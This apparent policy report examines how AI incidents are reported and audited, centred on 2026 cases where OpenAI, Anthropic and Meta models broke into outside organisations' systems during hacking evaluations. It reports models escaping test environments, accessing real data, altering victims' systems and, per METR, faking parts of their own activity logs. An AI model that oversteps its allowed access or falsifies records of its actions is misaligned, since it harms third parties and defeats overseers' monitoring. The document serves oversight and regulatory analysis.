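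In its July post, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack. Both statements are true, but only the dates given in August show that OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face had gone public. The July post also did not mention the signs from late May, perhaps because the investigators had not yet found them. A buyer who read only that post would have overrated OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI has since accepted that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

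Outsiders have examined only part of this history. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own report on 26 August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the two groups' investigation covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or fixed its causes. Readers still depend mostly on OpenAI's own account of what happened in May.

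### Anthropic and Meta

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar cases and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

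On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular, the contractor whose test environments were involved, and wrote to the three victims. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The test instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, and the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that its models tended to explain away strong evidence that the systems were real. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

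The September post bears on how far buyers can trust model cards. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and that the behaviour was worse than anything it had reported in its cards. Anthropic did not know about the problem when it wrote the cards, so it was not hiding it from buyers.

Meta's case is the hardest to reconstruct. On 5 August, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in an outside service, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to the Shepparton News. Huo called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in a radio interview, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox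 error* (Simon and Huo, 2026).

Two days later the Democratic senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta for the facts the other two companies had published, including when it detected the break-in, when it told the victim and whether it had notified any federal agency. She wanted a reply by 7 September.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 10–12 July | One in January, three from April onwards | Not in its statement |
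| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic | Not in its statement |
| Developer knew | 20 July | 24 July; August for the January case | Not in its statement |
| Victim told | By 21 July | 27 July; by 9 September for the January case | Not in its statement |
| Public told | 21 July | 30 July; 9 September for the January case | 5 August, after a press report |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed most of these incidents quickly once they knew about them. OpenAI took one day, and Anthropic took six days for its first three cases. Anthropic took longer to notice the break-ins, about three months for the one in April and seven for the one in January.

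Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. They favour licensing independent bodies to check AI companies. Their claim about disclosure fits Anthropic well, because the victims it reached had noticed nothing. It fits the other two cases less well, because Hugging Face had already announced its own break-in and Meta spoke after a leak. Still, a system that depends on victims noticing break-ins or employees leaking them will miss many incidents.

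There are signs that OpenAI has had more incidents than it disclosed. In a letter to the company, the Democratic senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an employee who had told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", and he asked for a complete list. Reuters later tied OpenAI to a May break-in at a German website that the company had not disclosed, according to Mission Local.

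### Why California did not require a report

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident".

| What counts | OpenAI's case |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's trained parameters, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result | No known death or injury |
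| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | Nothing near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result | OpenAI lost control for a time, but no known death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Arguable |

The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the kind of conduct involved, such as cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the harm was far too small to meet the definition.

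Only the deception category leaves much room for argument, because it does not require an injury. It applies only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The law's exclusion for safety tests covers only deception that the test was meant to elicit. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking, so KQED reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. According to Mission Local, METR found that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. The last condition, that the deception made a disaster on the law's scale more likely, is harder to satisfy, since a model that conceals its activity while looking for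 test answers may not have done so. However, OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about the possible loss of control over AI.

Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings on the logs. His office may have known more in private, and it later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But the timing shows a weakness in the process. The developer is the first to decide whether its incident must be reported, and the facts needed to decide may emerge only after weeks of investigation.

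Anthropic's cases more clearly fall outside the definition, because nobody is known to have been hurt and Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done. Meta has published too little for outsiders to tell whether the definition applies.

SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. The incident would have had to meet the same definition, and the state must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

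### The same facts under other laws

The laws in New York and Illinois did not yet apply in July 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the same date for most of the Illinois law. But the summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could mean that incident reporting starts a year later.

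While Congress was still writing to OpenAI for answers, The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the European Union's AI Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for the companies that signed it. Meta did not sign, so the deadlines don't apply to it.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
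| In force in July 2026? | Yes | No | No | Yes, but without fines until August |
| What counts | The four kinds of incident above | Almost the same four | Much the same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
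| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public gets | A yearly anonymized summary | No notice from the developer | No notice from the developer | No notice from the developer |

The newer New York and Illinois laws would have shortened the deadline without making OpenAI's case more clearly reportable. The New York State Senate's final text defines a critical safety incident in nearly the same words as California's law, and Greenberg Traurig's summary of the Illinois law lists the same four categories. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*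 (2026). Anthropic identified its first three cases on 24 July, so it would have had until 27 July to report them if the Illinois law had covered them.

An earlier version of New York's bill, also published by the State Senate, had a wider definition. It covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt yet. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that its case did not count under that wording. New York replaced that definition with California's narrower one before the law took effect.

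European law probably comes closest to covering the summer's events. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious incident involving a serious cybersecurity breach, and the examples include cyberattacks. The five days start when the company learns that its model was involved, so OpenAI would have had until 25 July and Anthropic until 29 July for its first three cases. It is debatable whether break-ins with limited damage are serious enough to require a report. The Act also leaves out models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, which may exclude the internal OpenAI model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was already on sale. Reports go to the AI Office, not the public, so a buyer can't tell whether any of the three companies filed one.

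### What airlines learn from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and the air traffic controllers had understood a routine landing clearance differently, and the crew descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning on to TWA.

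The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report a near miss to NASA, which has no power to punish them. At least two analysts read each report. If they see an urgent danger, they alert the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or whoever else can deal with it. NASA removes the details that would identify people and adds many of the reports to a public database. In return, the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines still have to report accidents through a separate, compulsory system.

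NASA has received more than two million reports. They can show that crews at different airlines keep making the same mistake at the same airport, which no single airline could see from its own records. Because people choose what to report, the reports can't show how often something goes wrong.

The AI break-ins also had a pattern that one company's records would not have shown. Anthropic and Meta both traced their cases to misconfigured test environments from Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* called this a problem in the supply chain for AI testing, not a set of unrelated failures. If someone had noticed the January case at the time and reported it to a body like NASA's, that body could have warned Irregular's other clients. Instead, the same kind of mistake continued to affect models for months.

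Nobody noticed in January, and a reporting system can't collect incidents that nobody has found. But a report can lead other companies to look. Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI's announcement.

Public databases built from news stories are a poor substitute for such a system. The OECD's monitor, which collects AI incidents from the press, has at least three machine-written entries on the Meta case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records changes to the victim's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records no damage. OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combines the case with an unrelated court ruling on children's mental health. Someone counting entries would find three incidents instead of one, and still not know whether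 the victim was harmed.

### Design choices in a reporting law

**Harm or near miss.** The American laws mostly wait for someone to get hurt. Suppose models escape from their test environments 20 times a year across the industry, and one escape in 200 injures someone. A law that counts only injuries would produce one report every ten years on average, while a law that counts escapes would produce 200 reports in that time, most of them early enough to help. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

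OpenAI had a near miss of this kind in late May. If a law had given it 15 days to report the unauthorized internet access, the state would have known by mid-June, several weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if the state had done nothing with the report, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write it, and a senior person would probably have had to approve it. That alone might have alerted the people who led the response on 5 July without knowing about the messages.

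All the disclosed break-ins happened during tests, and several involved models that the public could not use at the time. A law that covers only released models would miss many such cases. SB 53 also covers internal models, and its reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. An exception for safety tests makes sense if the model only does what the test requires inside a sealed environment, but not once the model has reached someone else's server.

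One incident report can't meet the needs of regulators, victims and buyers well. Regulators need technical detail, victims need to hear quickly, and buyers need to know whether the product they use has the same fault. California's system mainly informs the state. KQED notes that hacked companies in California often have to tell people about a data breach. However, a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, and the AI developer may be the only one who knows about it.

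OpenAI now supports compulsory notice to victims. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, proposed requiring developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organization whose security their models get past without permission, if the models materially access, alter or destroy protected systems or confidential information. This rule would probably cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the organizations Anthropic's models broke into. It would not have covered OpenAI's discovery in May, because the company did not yet know of any outside victim. California has taken up a related proposal to widen its reporting rules.

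Employees may see a problem before their company admits it. SB 53 gives certain employees a channel for reporting and exempts their reports from the public records law. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized figures on these reports. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further for one investigation by letting Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR.

AI incident reports are harder to anonymize than aviation reports. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, so a report without names could have come from many of them. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and anyone who read an anonymized summary of a break-in at a large host of AI models in July 2026 would think of OpenAI. California's yearly summary may therefore have to be very vague to keep readers from identifying the companies.

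Someone has to decide which incident reports need attention today. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list this triage among the early choices that will affect how California manages AI risks for years. Anthropic's wider search shows how much filtering may be needed. A first scan cut 481 million records to 9.2 million that showed some sign of internet access. Claude then reviewed those, and only the four already known incidents turned out to be serious. A company can do that filtering before it reports anything, but a small state office could not do it with raw logs.

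### Noise, legal exposure and security

Wider reporting could overwhelm officials with trivial reports if the rule covered every odd thing a model does. A narrower rule could cover any model that gets past a control meant to contain it, or enters a system its developer has no permission to use. Companies could send a short notice of each case and a full account of the few serious ones. Aviation reporting systems handle far more reports than frontier AI is likely to produce.

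Legal exposure is a bigger problem. California's Attorney General has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and a person who did what the models did might face criminal charges. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer that it write down as little as possible, or even that it not look for incidents. As The Next Web observed of the European rules, a company's duty to report begins only when it knows about an incident, and knowing can cost it money. A strict law could then penalize Anthropic, which searched hundreds of millions of records, but not a rival that never checked.

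Lawmakers could limit the use of a prompt, honest report as evidence against the company that filed it. The company would still be liable for the harm, and investigators could still prove that harm from other records. Lawmakers would be promising less than the FAA promises pilots, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars needs less reassurance than a pilot who could lose a licence. The law would also need to require some monitoring, since leniency does little to motivate a company that has decided not to look for incidents. OpenAI was not monitoring the models' reasoning while its tests ran. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

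Incident reports could teach attackers new methods or expose a victim whose systems are still weak, which is a good reason to delay or remove some details. Anthropic withheld most of its records to protect the organizations affected, and OpenAI told the supplier about the software flaws so that it could fix them. But an attacker would rarely benefit from knowing the dates, the model's name, the scale of the damage or whether the victim knows. Meta left out most of these details, and security is unlikely to explain all the omissions.

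Congress has tried to get more information by letter. After OpenAI replied to questions about its incidents, the Democratic congressman Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he had asked for. Such letters can embarrass a company but do not oblige it to answer. A bill to create a federal framework for incident reports was already before Congress, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

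### What a buyer would learn, and when

If a bank following the news kept models or passwords on Hugging Face, it could have changed the passwords and checked for intruders on 16 July 2026. On 21 July, any bank could have asked OpenAI whether the models had touched its systems. Most customers would have wanted to know whether the product they used might do the same thing, and only the later reports helped with that.

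The answers were fairly reassuring but depended on the set-up. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. A bank that calls the model from its own software may not have those controls, so it should ask OpenAI which ones apply. Anthropic reported that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the company's three main incidents, and that the automatic-mode controls in its programming tool, Claude Code, would have blocked two.

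The model version also matters. In a simulated repeat of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warned that models may behave differently in a simulation, but a bank using Mythos 5 still had reason to ask about upgrading.

The bank would have learned almost nothing under California's law alone. The state's first yearly summary, due in 2027, will probably omit the Hugging Face case because the state decided it did not qualify. Officials in New York and Illinois will learn of incidents sooner because those states set shorter deadlines, but shorter deadlines alone will not inform customers.

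OpenAI is drafting its own framework for reporting incidents, and Anthropic plans to publish regular findings on its models' behaviour between model cards. Both companies will choose what to include. A bank with enough bargaining power could ask for a firmer commitment in its contract, requiring the supplier to tell it within a few days if the model the bank uses, or a closely related one, gets past the controls placed on it, even if nobody was hurt and no law requires a report.

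## Proposals for licensed independent verifiers

Most outside checks on a model now come from evaluators the developer has invited or from governments that may not publish what they find. Several proposals from 2026 would add independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses to check whether developers meet safety standards. California has passed two laws on the subject, and members of Congress have proposed a federal version. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been planning their own standards body, which would approve auditors without government involvement.

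| | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Federal FRONTIER Act | Industry standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it stands | Signed in September 2026; main rules due by 2028 | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | In September 2026, the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 |
| Who approves the checkers | A state agency | The Commerce Department | The body itself |
| Who pays them | The company they assess may pay | The developer | Not announced |
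| What they check | Risks from any AI system; compliance with state law | Whether the largest developers do enough about catastrophic risk | Probably testing before release and incident reporting |
| Access | Whatever the company agrees to | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Not announced |
| If a company does badly | No penalty under SB 813 | A published report and, in an emergency, suspension of the model | Not announced |

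### California's voluntary system

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write rules for designating verifiers (signed text reproduced by GovBuddy, 2026). Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and test methods. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending verifiers that misrepresent facts, have serious conflicts of interest or fail to protect sensitive data.

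AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. These auditors check whether AI systems comply with state law, while SB 813's verifiers assess risk more broadly.

SB 813 does not require any company to hire a verifier. It gives verifiers no right of access and does not require them to publish their findings. Verifiers must report to the state every year, but only on matters such as their methods and funding, not on what they found about any model.

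A developer might still hire a licensed verifier to win customers or to prepare for a lawsuit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The 2025 version of the bill would have protected companies more, by giving certified developers a defence against some injury claims.

SB 813 has an advantage for ordinary buyers because it isn't limited to frontier models or catastrophes. A vendor that sells banks a tool for answering complaints could ask a verifier to measure how often the tool misstates customers' rights, which the federal bill would not cover.

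### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the federal bill, which the House referred to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it hasn't passed by then.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of outside check. One would require every "large" developer to hire an auditor each year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. A developer counts as large if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million. As with California's SB 53, a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

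A developer counts as "very large" if it has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion over the same period. It would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each.

This would be a significant change, because the developer would no longer write the standard by which outsiders judge it. But the new standard is very hard to apply. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and might cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm equals the benefits when the chance of catastrophe is 2%. Two competent verifiers who put the chance at 1% and 3% would reach opposite conclusions, and nobody can currently estimate such a risk that precisely.

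The bill sets out what happens after an assessment:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommended fixes.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department the main findings and the verifier's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

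The developer could not soften a report before the government saw it, whereas Anthropic had the right to block METR's October review. If officials thought a company had redacted too much, they could ask the department to look at the full version.

However, the bill sets no fine for a developer that replies on time but refuses to make the changes. It leaves the department to decide when corrective action is compulsory. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, first for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. A company that ignored the order could face fines of up to $10 million a day.

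Buyers would probably find this more predictable than the export-control directive that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June. The government would have to publish each final order, including its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, apart from any redactions. It would not have to publish the initial suspension, so a bank could still lose a model for weeks without an official explanation.

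The bill also defines a reportable incident more broadly than California does. A developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, which would probably cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

In return, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. That could displace parts of SB 53 and block most of what California now wants to do.

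### An industry body without a regulator behind it

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

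*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not specified its enforcement powers. The Chinese news article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) adds that the body would determine how companies should fulfill their earlier voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself.

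The planned AI body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine American brokers or bar them from the industry. FINRA has this power because most brokers that deal with the public must by law belong to it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves most of its rules. The AI body would have no government agency overseeing it, and a developer that disliked a decision could presumably leave.

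The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order stalled. 李 reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, so the body might at first not cover some of the models a buyer wants to compare.

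An industry body could still do some good before California's rules come in 2028. If three leading developers agreed to report the same tests under the same conditions, buyers could compare their model cards much more easily.

### California's plan for compulsory checks

On 18 November California proposed going much further than its new laws. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists recommendations that state officials developed with four outside experts:

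- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check companies during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more safety incidents.
- Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input.

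These are only recommendations, and most would need legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly when he takes office in January. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum, a position that conflicts with the FRONTIER Act's limits on state rules.

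The shutdown power would work best for models that a developer runs on its own servers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, neither the developer nor the state can reliably switch off every copy.

### What four levels of audit would let a buyer conclude

Buyers can easily misread a verifier's report if they don't know how much the verifier took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. The third column below applies them to the example of a bank choosing a model.

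| Level | How the audit works | What the bank could conclude | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors study a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them | The claims they checked held up, assuming the company was honest with them | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole | The company's wider safety practices held up too, including those for internal models | Proposed as a near-term goal for leading developers |
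| AAL-3 | Auditors take less for granted and cover more of the company's systems and risks | The findings depend much less on the company's word | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Auditors check continuously, using methods that can withstand deception | The company has not deceived them about anything important, and the findings are current | Not yet |

The levels describe how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the model is. An AAL-2 audit could find that a company's safeguards are terrible, and the bank should put more weight on that finding than on a favourable AAL-1 report.

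METR's October review of Anthropic probably fell short of AAL-1 because METR worked only from a written report. The FRONTIER Act's assessments would be closer to AAL-2, since verifiers would have access to staff and internal systems and would cover models that customers can't buy.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that audit findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. If an auditor approved a model in March and the developer changed its safeguards in April, a buyer could no longer rely on the March result. They want audits to cover unreliable performance and data theft as well as catastrophes, a scope closer to most buyers' concerns than that of the FRONTIER Act.

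### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Even a verifier with full access has a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays it. In purely financial terms, it does better to overlook a fault when:

chance of losing the client × value of the client > chance of exposure × penalty

Suppose a client is worth $10 million to a verifier, and reporting a serious fault adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing that client. Reporting the fault then costs the verifier $3 million on average. If the verifier overlooks the fault, it has a 5% chance of being caught and paying a $20 million penalty, which costs $1 million on average. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's rules for annual audits both ban payment that depends on the result, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a verifier whose fee is fixed can still lose next year's contract over a harsh report.

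The best evidence that this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

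They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. At the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

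Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year were more honest under the new one, so the main problem was the arrangement, not unskilled or unusually dishonest auditors.

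Plants with the new auditors also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The worst polluters made most of the reductions.

The researchers made the changes together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment alone would achieve. California's law and the federal bill leave out most of these changes.

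| Change in Gujarat | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No, the company chooses | No, the developer chooses |
| Payment from a common pool | No | No |
| Repeat measurements | Not required | The Commerce Department can order another assessment |
| Reward for accuracy | No | No, but a verifier can lose its licence for poor work |

Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored SB 813 and supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that a competitive market will work if verifiers are accountable for "real-world outcomes". The bill does let the government revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out to be too risky. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, so it has a good reason to record the problems it finds in writing.

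Catastrophes are too rare to reveal which verifiers are careless. Suppose a careful verifier leaves a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year and a careless one leaves 1%. After ten years, the careful verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record and the careless one has 90%. The government would learn more by having a second team repeat some of the assessments, as the Gujarat researchers did.

The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protection might persuade more organizations to become verifiers, but it makes the threat of losing a licence even more important.

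Gujarat's approach would be harder to copy in AI. A technician can measure a chimney's smoke again and get a fairly clear answer, but evaluators still disagree about how to test a model. There are also few large developers and qualified verifiers, so random assignment might send a biology team to investigate a cybersecurity problem.

Choosing a verifier at random from a shortlist of suitable ones would avoid the worst mismatches, and paying verifiers from a common fund would be easier still. If six developers each paid $10 million a year into a public fund, it could spend $60 million a year on assessments, and no verifier would depend on pleasing a particular client. Brundage and colleagues urge research into such payment models. They also want standard contracts to stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

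### Too few evaluators, with too many ties

Brundage and colleagues list a shortage of auditors among the most urgent problems. The FRONTIER Act allows for this shortage by starting the verification requirement a year after the government licenses the first verifier that can take on a client. The bill also lets verifiers subcontract work to specialists but keeps them responsible for the result. Subcontracting would help a small organization cover both biology and hacking, but it wouldn't increase the number of specialists in either field.

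Stricter rules on independence could worsen the shortage of qualified verifiers. Many of the people who know how to examine a frontier model have worked at a company that builds them. A two-year waiting period would prevent some conflicts of interest but would also exclude some of the best candidates.

The critic Gyges has already argued that METR is too close to Anthropic, and the industry body could add to these ties. According to 李, its possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. If Barnes took the job, she would be advising a body that certifies auditors and whose approval METR might want.

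The proposal for assurance levels has a similar weakness. People from METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions helped write it, and all three organizations could get more work if audits became standard. These contributors also know more than most people about how audits work, so their interest in the outcome is a reason to check the argument rather than dismiss it.

Another objection concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has argued that the movement's donors fund much of the network that warns about AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder close to the movement, has supported Apollo Research. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

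These ties could bias evaluators in opposite directions. Someone who expects a catastrophe might judge every developer too harshly, while someone whose friends work at Anthropic might judge it too leniently. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to report their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry, but it does not settle whether a grant from an investor in Anthropic would count against them. A mix of verifiers, including accounting firms and product-testing companies with no connection to the movement, would make any shared bias easier to spot.

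### Capture and the cost to small companies

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies bend rules in their own favour, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals. 李 reports that some people worry the industry body could do this to open-weight developers, because three of their largest competitors would set the standards.

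That worry is reasonable, but it applies less to the FRONTIER Act, whose heaviest duties fall on the largest companies and whose standards come from the government. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for not fixing detailed technical standards in law, which lets the rules change as models do. But flexible rules also give lobbyists more chances to influence them, so someone outside the industry would have to keep watching. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the verifiers' independence.

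Verifiers could compete by being lenient, because developers are their customers. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage bonds could choose among credit rating agencies and tended to favour those that gave generous ratings. Fathom is right that competition can produce better methods, but only if lenient verifiers face consequences.

An earlier draft of the federal bill also met resistance over cost. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, replied in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful" models, not startups.

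The bill's spending thresholds support Franklin's position. A $2 million assessment would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $10 million. This objection applies more strongly to California's November plan because it calls for baseline standards for all AI companies. The state could reduce the burden by requiring much less of small developers.

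### False assurance

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, supports careful outside assessment but warns that a bad system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), it cites as an example a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change much.

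*Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) found that only 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit. Employers had wide discretion to decide whether the law applied to their tools, so a missing audit did not prove that an employer had broken the law. A job applicant who had heard that the city audits hiring software would have been misled.

A licence could mislead buyers about what a verifier has checked. A bank might assume that a developer's model gives customers accurate answers because a government-approved verifier had assessed the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would have assessed only catastrophic risk. To prevent one misunderstanding, SB 813 requires the state to declare prominently that its standards are not an endorsement of any AI system.

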